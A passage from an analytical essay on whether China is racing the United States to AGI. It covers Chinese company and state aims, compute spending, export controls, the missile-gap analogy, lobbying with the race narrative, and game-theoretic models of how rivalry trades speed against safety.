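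These programmes could still contribute to AGI unintentionally. Dozens of cities subsidise computing power and researchers, and one of the resulting companies may help develop it. But local officials who compete with neighbouring provinces for start-ups are not racing the United States to AGI.

### The companies

Chinese company leaders speak about AGI more plainly than the government does. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has openly made it his company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI "a certainty" and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. In January 2026 senior figures from Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a summit hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

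Chinese AI companies have also begun to discuss recursive self-improvement. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These aims resemble OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher, but the Chinese companies have not published comparable targets with dates.

Chinese laboratories generally mean something more modest by AGI than many Americans do. Graylin and colleagues found that they generally define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. This helps explain why High Capacity finds that China's AI executives talk about AGI often, while Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) says that they seldom discuss it as a turning point in human history, with Liang and Wu among the exceptions. Many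 of them may want to build AI that can do most jobs without expecting it to give one company or country a decisive strategic advantage.

The difference affects their motives more than the models they are trying to build. If a race requires a shared aim, China's leading AI companies come much closer than its government to racing American ones.

They certainly behave as competitors. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes an escalating "model race" in which Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have narrowed the gap with the United States by releasing cheap open-weight models. But it presents the race largely as a commercial contest between companies that charge for closed models and companies that give theirs away, with electricity as a new battleground for "scale and profit". Wu's talk of superintelligence has a commercial side too. Alibaba wants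 its Qwen models to become an "Android for the AI era", and many of the developers who build on them will need to rent computing power, which Alibaba sells.

DeepSeek fits this commercial picture least well. Graylin and colleagues report that it has no conventional business model, that the state now owns part of it, and that its valuation depends on the expectation that the state will guarantee its future. It is moving towards models that handle images and sound as well as text because it considers this necessary for AGI. A company that aims at AGI, does not depend on customers and has state backing could race even when racing was unprofitable. How much the state influences DeepSeek's research is not public.

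Writing for CNAS in August 2026, Stokes examined four "lenses", or competing interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. He judged the reality to be "a messy and still-developing mix of all the lenses". In his view, AGI was rising on the government's list of priorities, but it was not the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. This is a reasonable summary, given that DeepSeek and the industry ministry want different things, but it leaves open which of them would prevail if AGI seemed close.

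### Compute and capital

The strongest evidence against the claim that China is racing to AGI is how little it spends compared with the United States. The figures below come from Chan, except the chip quality estimate, which comes from Graylin and colleagues.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company's investment | Alibaba: over $53 billion in AI over three years | Microsoft: about $80 billion in 2025 alone |
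| Plans for 2026 | No comparable total | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft: $650 billion |
| AI chips | Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, and Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 | Single companies deploy hundreds of thousands of stronger chips |
| Quality of domestic chips | About two generations behind the leaders | Nvidia's Blackwell chips lead |

Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year. The four American companies will spend an average of about $163 billion each in 2026, nine times as much. Smaller Chinese developers have even less to spend. Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI, companies get lower valuations on domestic stock markets than on foreign ones, and the government is reluctant to let its leading firms list abroad.

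Electricity is China's main advantage. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, mostly solar and wind. If the new plants ran at a fifth of their capacity on average, they would supply about 108 gigawatts. American data centres are expected to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 49 gigawatts. A shortage of power is therefore unlikely to hold Chinese companies back.

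### Constraint or choice

Low spending can mean that China does not want AGI, or that it wants AGI but cannot buy what it needs. Alibaba's investment could be $53 billion because it cannot get more chips, or because it is not interested in AGI and is buying only as many chips as its customers will pay for. Chan attributes China's approach to both a shortage of compute and capital and government policy.

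China's behavior is more informative when a constraint loosens. When the United States allowed sales of the H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI within two years and thought the winner would take everything should have let the chips in at once. Beijing's choice suggests that it wanted independence from American suppliers more than faster training. It might also suggest that the government expects a long race, in which a strong chip industry in 2032 matters more than a better model in 2027.

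By contrast, ByteDance and Tencent were willing to buy H200s. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese developers still do most of their near-frontier training on Blackwell-class chips abroad, through foreign partners, and spend scarce engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips. A company that only wanted AI for factories and shopping could use smaller models. Constraint therefore explains more of the companies' low spending than of the state's.

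The share of its chips that a company uses for training is also evidence of its priorities. Suppose a Chinese company has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 of them to train its next model, while an American rival has a million of the same chips and trains with 300,000. The American company trains with five times as much compute, but the Chinese company devotes 60% of its chips to training and the American one only 30%. These shares reflect what each company wants better than the totals do, because the totals depend on how many chips each can obtain. But a company may also devote a large share to training because it has few paying customers and so has little else to do with its chips.

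The state's own spending is some evidence, though not decisive, that China is not racing to AGI. Chan calls the state's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry "Manhattan Project-like". As early as 2014, China aimed to lead in semiconductors by 2030, but he credits American restrictions with sharply accelerating the effort, so this is a clear case of one government changing its pace in response to the other. Chinese factories now aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one or two years. This race is for chips, which are equally useful for AGI, face recognition and weather forecasts.

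A new $138 billion state venture fund has "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, as a key target. Some Chinese researchers think embodied AI is the path to AGI, because a machine learns general intelligence by acting in the world and enlarging language models will not produce it. The fund's focus therefore does not necessarily show a preference for factories over AGI. American observers who look only for giant language models could mistake a different route to AGI for a lack of interest in it.

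Tighter American rules on renting chips abroad, issued in November 2026, may show how committed Chinese companies are to building AGI. If the companies lose much of their foreign compute and respond by moving domestic chips from customer service to training, they are determined to stay near the frontier. If they instead stop training large models and build applications on what they have, their interest in AGI was weaker than their executives suggested in speeches. The clearest sign that the state is racing would be a decision to take chips from several companies and give them to one.

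### The October export proposal

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including those for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

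According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Reuters had already reported on July 7 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, and officials had discussed the issue with large technology companies, including access to unreleased models. But the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that the government was not pressing them to close their models. The visitors thought that either the laboratories had not been told, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed models. The October draft treats open source more lightly, which fits the last explanation best.

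The proposal shows that the Chinese government now considers some of its AI worth withholding from foreigners, as the American government does with chips, but not that it is trying to reach AGI first. China has also restricted exports of its rare-earth processing technology to protect an industrial lead and gain bargaining power, and it could have the same motives here. A state that believed its models were about to bring world domination would hardly let foreigners query them, since rivals can use the answers to train copies.

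The draft does weaken one argument for the view that China is not racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, in The Wire China, thought the government was unlikely to withdraw its support for open models because they bring it goodwill and a worldwide community of developers. A company that is behind loses little by giving its models away, because it has few secrets that the leader lacks. If a Chinese company had the world's best model and the ministry refused a licence to release it, that would be much stronger evidence of China's intentions than today's open releases are. *Qiushi* condemned unilateral export controls by "individual countries" a month after the ministry published its own proposal.

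### What a secret programme would look like

A lack of public evidence could also mean that China is hiding an AGI programme, though outsiders could probably detect a very large one. A data centre on the American scale needs buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that satellites can photograph, and more chips than a buyer can easily obtain unnoticed. Foreign intelligence agencies could also watch for procurement contracts, sudden censorship of discussion about AGI, and well-known researchers who stop publishing and travelling.

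A medium-sized programme would be much easier to hide. One that used 100,000 domestic chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, would need 140 megawatts. That is about one four-thousandth of the generating capacity that China added in 2025, too little to show up in national electricity statistics. The chips would make up 8% of the 1.25 million that Huawei and Cambricon together expect to supply in 2026, so an analyst whose estimate of chip production was off by a tenth could miss the programme.

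Even when observers can see a data centre, they can't tell what its chips are doing, because the same building can run a shopping app and train a model. The state could also place its programme inside a known company such as DeepSeek, whose ordinary work would explain the chips and the staff. Researchers might stop publishing because their work has become secret, but American companies have also cut back on sharing research for commercial reasons. Foreign testers see only released models, so a company could release an older model and keep its newest one for the government.

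CNAS advises the United States to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Tracking inputs works best for detecting a programme that succeeds by using more chips than anyone else. It would miss a programme that succeeded through a far more efficient method, which might need only a few thousand chips and a small group of researchers. Because they are short of chips, Chinese laboratories already put more of their effort into efficiency than American ones do.

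## How the belief in a race spreads and acts

If Americans wrongly believe that China is racing to AGI, the United States may hurry for no good reason, and China may then hurry in response. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore considered the dangers of race talk separately from those of an actual race. Either could make conflict more likely or lead developers to cut corners on safety. A company that thinks a rival is close behind has the same reason to skip a safety test whether or not it is right.

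Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the race was more than rhetoric, noting that AI companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and that states such as China had announced ambitious goals. In slides for the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that "beliefs matter" and sketched how a race to AGI in particular might begin. AGI was then speculative, but people could come to believe that it was imminent and that only a few could win.

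### How a belief can make itself true

The belief in a race starts to spread when one country says it is in one and builds faster. Its rival hears the speeches, sees the new data centres and speeds up too. The first country then takes the rival's faster pace as proof that the race was real. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a Cambridge anthology warn that the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

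Suppose two countries, A and B, each spend $50 billion a year on AI for reasons of their own, plus half of whatever they think the other is spending. If both have good information, each spends $100 billion. Now suppose A's analysts always overestimate B's spending by a factor of two. They report $200 billion, so A raises its own spending to 50 + 100 = $150 billion. B, which has accurate information about A, responds by spending 50 + 75 = $125 billion. A's analysts now report $250 billion, and A raises its spending again. The increases get smaller each time, and A settles at $200 billion and B at $150 billion.

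A's analysts are still wrong, because they now think B is spending $300 billion. But they are right that B's spending has risen by half, and they may not realise that their own mistake caused the rise. If they corrected the mistake, both countries would gradually return to spending $100 billion.

A false belief on one side leads to a race only if the rival reacts to it. If B had ignored A and kept spending $100 billion, A would have wasted $50 billion a year and no race would have followed.

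### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was about to gain a large lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to the United States. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) records how official American estimates then changed. The last row below comes from a later estimate published by the State Department.

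| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could reach 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |
| 1963, looking back | Only four launchers for the first-generation missile, all at one site |

The United States had about forty operational ICBMs in 1961, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022). The missile gap with the Soviet Union was about ten to one in America's favour.

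Self-interest explains only part of the error. The Army and Navy had expected 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Air Force operated America's ICBMs and stood to gain most from a larger programme. But even the lowest estimate was more than ten times too high, so officials with less to gain were also badly wrong.

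A lack of evidence misled all of them. American intelligence could follow Soviet missile tests but could not see the factories or most of the places where missiles might be. According to the CIA history, the estimators would have preferred to give no numbers, and did so only because the threat was so important and defence planners needed them. They also decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployed missiles did not mean there were none. In April 1960 a group of intelligence officers reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site, yet the official estimate was much the same that November, when John F. Kennedy won the presidential election after campaigning on the missile gap.

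The Soviet government encouraged the mistake. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In September 1961 the American intelligence agencies wrote in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department, 1961) that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". A weak state may want to look strong to its rival, even if this makes the rival build faster.

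The missile gap is good evidence that a false belief can speed up the side that holds it. The Bulletin argues that the American rush was unnecessary and hastened a world in which a president has minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The missile gap is weaker evidence that the belief made itself true. According to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviet Union had begun urgent work on a better missile in about 1958, and its leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. By October 1963 the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 launchers. American missile sites may have affected how many more it built after that, as the estimate predicted, but much of the growth would have happened anyway.

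The atomic bomb is a closer match. Many of the scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project feared a German bomb, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build one. The American project went ahead, and Soviet spies stole its secrets, which let the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner than it could have alone. The mistaken belief in a race with Germany thus helped start a real race with the Soviet Union. The Bulletin nevertheless argues that the scientists were right to push for the project in 1942, given how little they knew.

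Satellite photographs ended the mistaken belief in a missile gap within months. A similar mistake about AI might last longer because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI cannot be counted as planes and missiles can. The engineer Missy Cummings, quoted in the Bulletin, says that a state can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that others may then spend heavily trying to match something nobody has achieved. The CIA could not test a missile in a Soviet factory. Governments can test the AI models a rival has released, but not the ones it keeps secret.

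### Who built the narrative

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American actors largely created the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence. He particularly objects to the idea that China is racing for a decisive strategic advantage, calling it a "dangerous fiction" because it misdescribes China and could become self-fulfilling. The known evidence about China's aims supports his view more strongly for the government than for companies such as DeepSeek.

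He returned to the subject in April 2026 with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Their paper, "When the Chips Are Down", traces how the American technology industry has used the race narrative to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. It follows the narrative from 2017 to 2026 and compares what technology leaders said about China with the policies they wanted. It draws on advertisements, congressional testimony, submissions to government, lobbying campaigns, and the careers and investments of the people involved. One of the four sets out much of the argument in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which also quotes specialists on China.

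In this account, American fears of losing to China began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon published a paid advertising article describing the United States as on the brink of a contest at least as important as the space race. Mark Zuckerberg, who had been courting the Chinese government in 2016, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying after his company, Facebook, had let a political consultancy obtain its users' data.

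The table lists some later and larger requests and one early one. The last column shows what happened afterwards, which the request may or may not have caused.

| Who | Claim | Request | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding | One official concluded that it was a "sales pitch" |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | More military spending on AI | The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 |
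| A campaign funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A Californian bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill, which required safety tests | The governor vetoed it |
| OpenAI, 2025 | American AI had to prevail over Chinese "autocratic, authoritarian AI" | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules | The government's AI plan backed the first two |
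| Anthropic | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports | The government has tightened some controls and loosened others |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports | The government allowed sales of H200 chips to China |

In its 2025 submission, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. Wang went further the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, taking out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

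The last two rows of the table show that Anthropic and Nvidia both want America to win but draw opposite conclusions about selling chips to China. Each conclusion suits the company's business, because Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia wants to sell chips to the companies that make them. Since the race narrative can support either policy, it cannot by itself explain which one the government chose.

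### What the critics may have wrong

A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but does not make it false. Anthropic may gain from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, and China may still be dangerous with powerful AI. The critics' interests also need checking. Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, has supported both people who spread the narrative and some who now attack it. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded two of the research groups that the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's views.

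Not everyone who believes in the race started with a financial interest in it. Jason Matheny studied threats to human survival at Oxford before he worked on AI policy in Washington, where he was among the officials behind the first chip controls. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his warning about China in 2024 and launched his hedge fund shortly afterwards, though he may have planned the fund while he was writing. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, which gives him a reason to keep repeating the warning.

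Governments and experts may also have done more than companies to spread the idea. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, reviewed the academic and policy literature and found that state actors and policy pundits largely drove the "cold war" framing, because they saw AI's military uses as vital to national security. The narrative they studied is slightly different, since it need not involve superintelligence. The two accounts are compatible if officials already worried about Chinese technology in general and companies then gave them a more dramatic version of that worry.

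Belief in a race may also be stronger in China than the word "fiction" suggests. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the former White House official R. David Edelman said the idea of a race was "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in America, where politicians used it more as a tool. He still agreed with his colleague Kyle Chan that "race" is the wrong word for the relationship as a whole.

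Chan's own contribution suggests a more basic limit to the critics' argument. He thinks American laboratories are racing one another to AGI, and that this race drives their spending on data centres, estimated at a trillion dollars or more for 2027. If he is right and Americans stopped believing in a race with China, the companies would lose a useful argument against regulation, but OpenAI would still worry about Google, and competition of that kind is their main reason to hurry.

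### Influence on American policy

There is far more evidence that companies used the China argument than that it changed anyone's mind. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz wanted to stop states from regulating AI and argued, as Lawfare reports, that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". The Senate removed the proposed ban on state regulation by 99 votes to 1. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, therefore overstated the argument's power when she told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington that people can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

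Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the Californian bill, as its opponents wanted, but gave a different reason. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models instead of the riskiest uses. He may also have had China in mind, but his explanation does not depend on it.

It is also hard to tell whether warnings about China help companies win military contracts. Transformer notes that Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, but Wang did not testify about Chinese spending until July 2023, so his testimony cannot have won him that deal. He may have made the same case privately earlier. The Pentagon also had its own reasons to want AI, and its leaders were already warning about China in 2019, when Defense Secretary Mark Esper called on technology companies to work with the military.

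The chip controls of October 2022 are the best evidence that the belief affected policy. Transformer cites a *Wired* investigation that traced much of the work on the controls to a few people who had worked together at a Washington research centre and in the White House. Several were worried about advanced AI before they took office. In January 2025, Axios reporters who had spoken to Joe Biden's senior officials wrote that the administration had designed its every move to stop China from reaching advanced AI first. These officials had the power to act on their belief, and they say they did. The controls reduced Nvidia's sales, so the officials' own belief explains them better than persuasion by the industry does.

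When Trump called off the signing ceremony for his order on early access to AI models in May 2026, he cited America's lead over China. The episode shows how hard it is to tell whether belief in a race influences a decision or only justifies it. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg and David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, had played a key role in lobbying him not to sign. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Elon Musk also spoke to him, and all three men did so within about a day of the planned ceremony. But one of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the ceremony was postponed because several chief executives could not attend.

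The lobbying very probably mattered, since the order collapsed within hours of those conversations. The role of the China argument is less clear. Zuckerberg and Sacks may have persuaded Trump that the order would help China. Or they may have told him that the order was regulation, which he dislikes, and the China argument then gave him a better reason to offer in public. Edelman thinks the second pattern is more common, and calls the race mostly "a rationalization of policy".

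Officials who invoke a race only to justify decisions they have already made can still end up bound by that justification. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of military systems and told them to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment between humans and AI. Officers have to follow that instruction whether or not the people who wrote it believed in the race.

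### The reaction in China

The belief in a race can fulfil itself only if China responds. Most of the evidence that it has done so concerns chips, where American export controls sped up Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls may well have stimulated innovation in China rather than holding it back.

In one case, policy based on the belief in a race may have helped produce new evidence for that belief. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks said that R1 showed "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. If the chip shortage caused by American export controls forced DeepSeek to find the efficient methods behind its models, then those controls helped produce the model that Sacks took as proof of a race. But DeepSeek also wanted to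 build AGI and had OpenAI's example to follow, so it might have released a similar model without the controls.

There is little evidence that American words alone have changed China's behaviour. Transformer reported that at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just after Washington published its plan "Winning the Race", a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's testimony, but it suggests a plausible way for talk of a race to do harm. A Chinese official who proposes a safety rule has to explain to colleagues why China should slow down when the Americans have announced that they will not. American opponents of regulation make the same argument about China.

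Talk of a race has not made cooperation impossible, since Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI's risks. Rendall and colleagues wrote the following month that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urged the United States not to provoke it into a race.

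## How rivalry changes the choice between speed and safety

A developer that believes a rival is close behind has a reason to spend less time on safety. Armstrong and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out how strong that reason is in "Racing to the Precipice", which they circulated in 2013 and published in *AI & Society* in 2016. Several later models build on theirs.

### The model

In a simple model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, which reflects how fast it could work without precautions. Each also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s, regardless of the precautions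 the other teams took.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds a rival winning safely. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so a team that is ahead in capability can use its lead to take more precautions than its rivals without falling behind. If complete safety would delay a team by ten months, a lead of 0.2 would let it spend two extra months on safety.

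Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore holds back as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e, capped at 1. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The table gives results for a lead of 0.2.

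| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

When enmity is 0.5, the leader stops at a safety level of 0.4 because the follower would undercut a level of 0.6. The follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth nearly 0.4 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3. When the leader chooses 0.4, the follower would have to go below 0.2 to win, which would be worth less than the 0.2 it gets by losing.

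The formula gives the safest stable outcome. A follower that is going to lose anyway gains nothing from its precautions. If it dropped them all, the leader would have to lower its own level of precautions to 0.2 at either level of enmity.

In the model, two equally capable teams end up with no safety unless their enmity is zero, because each can get ahead by cutting safety slightly more than the other. This result is too extreme to be a forecast, but it shows why the nearest rival matters most. Suppose, as a guess, that complete safety would delay development by a year. A six-month lead over China would then be a lead of 0.5, enough for complete safety at an enmity of 0.5. But an American company that is level with its American competitors cannot use that lead for safety, because they would overtake it if it slowed down.

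### Why knowing more can make things worse

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams know different amounts about one another. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting safety.

Suppose n teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety slightly loses the amount of the cut in the cases where it would have won anyway, so its expected loss is the cut divided by n. The cut also raises its chance of winning by the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The expected gain equals the expected loss when s = μ/(en).

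With two teams, the paper's formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, safety is highest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without that knowledge would only slightly improve its chance of winning by cutting safety. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is just behind, knows that cutting safety may decide the race. In the lower row, public information is safer than private information because some leaders learn that they are far enough ahead to be careful.

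Adding competitors usually raises the risk too. When all capabilities are public and μ and enmity both equal 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that teams were close to ignorant of their own capability, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. AI companies are now nearer to the case of public information, since anyone can test a released model, although companies still know little about one another's unreleased models.

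The finding depends on assuming that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a quantity called decisiveness. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 98% of the time when it is 20. In this model, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, the benefit of discovering that one side is far ahead outweighs the harm of discovering that the two are close. Whether companies and governments should want to know less about their rivals therefore depends on how much a small lead matters, which is also the main disagreement about the prize.

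### Awareness of the prize, the danger and the rivals

As people become more aware of the stakes in AI, they may learn about the size of the prize, the danger, or their rivals' progress. These kinds of information have different effects in the model.

A team's enmity is (W − L)/(W − D), where W is the value it places on its own success, L the value it places on a rival's success and D the value it places on a disaster. The table starts from an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2 and assumes that both teams learn the same thing.

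| What the teams learn | W | L | D | Enmity | Lead | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The prize is larger and the winner keeps it | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| The prize is larger and everyone benefits | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A disaster would be far worse | 10 | 5 | −40 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The follower is closer than they thought | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

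A larger prize makes teams less careful only if the winner keeps most of it. Someone who expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage will set the loser's payoff, L, very low, while someone who expects followers to share in the benefits will set it close to the winner's payoff, W. So two governments that agree AI will transform the world could still have very different reasons to hurry.

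Competitors could therefore also become safer by agreeing to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a promise by every company to donate part of any enormous profit from AI. Suppose enmity is 1, companies pledge half of the prize, and each values a donated dollar at 60% of one it keeps. Winning is then worth 0.8 and losing 0.3, so enmity falls to 0.625 and a leader that is 0.2 ahead raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.32. The companies would have to trust the winner to pay, even though it might by then be powerful enough to refuse.

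Learning that a disaster would be worse makes both teams more careful, because losing to a safe rival looks better by comparison. But learning that safety takes longer to achieve has the opposite effect. If complete safety needs 20 months of work instead of ten, a two-month lead covers a tenth of the work instead of a fifth, and the leader's safety falls by half. Developers who learn that AI is hard to control may conclude both that a disaster would be worse and that safety takes longer, so the effect on their caution is uncertain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the size of the catastrophe deters nobody, because everyone bears it equally whoever moves first.

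Learning that the follower is close reduces safety, and learning that it is far behind increases it. One experiment gives some support to the idea that people respond more to their rivals than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more immediately, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or drawing the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

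The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed, and the effect of a player's position was statistically weaker than that of the opponent's last move. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a danger they share with their rivals.

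### Which game the competitors are playing

People who think an AI race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) examines when this description is accurate. In its model, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build it. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, c, because of the added danger.

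Suppose that building AGI first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to 25%. With a cost of 1, the payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's first in each cell:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
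| **Country 1 accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, Country 1 gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If its rival accelerates, it gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back, so it accelerates either way. Country 2 reasons in the same way, and both get 5 when they could have had 6 by both holding back. Even if they agreed to hold back, each would do better by breaking the agreement.

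If the danger is greater and the cost is 3, the game changes:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now each country prefers to hold back if the other does, because it gets 6 instead of 5. But it still prefers to accelerate if the other accelerates. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt. An agreement to hold back can last if each country is confident that the other will keep it, because neither then gains by breaking it.

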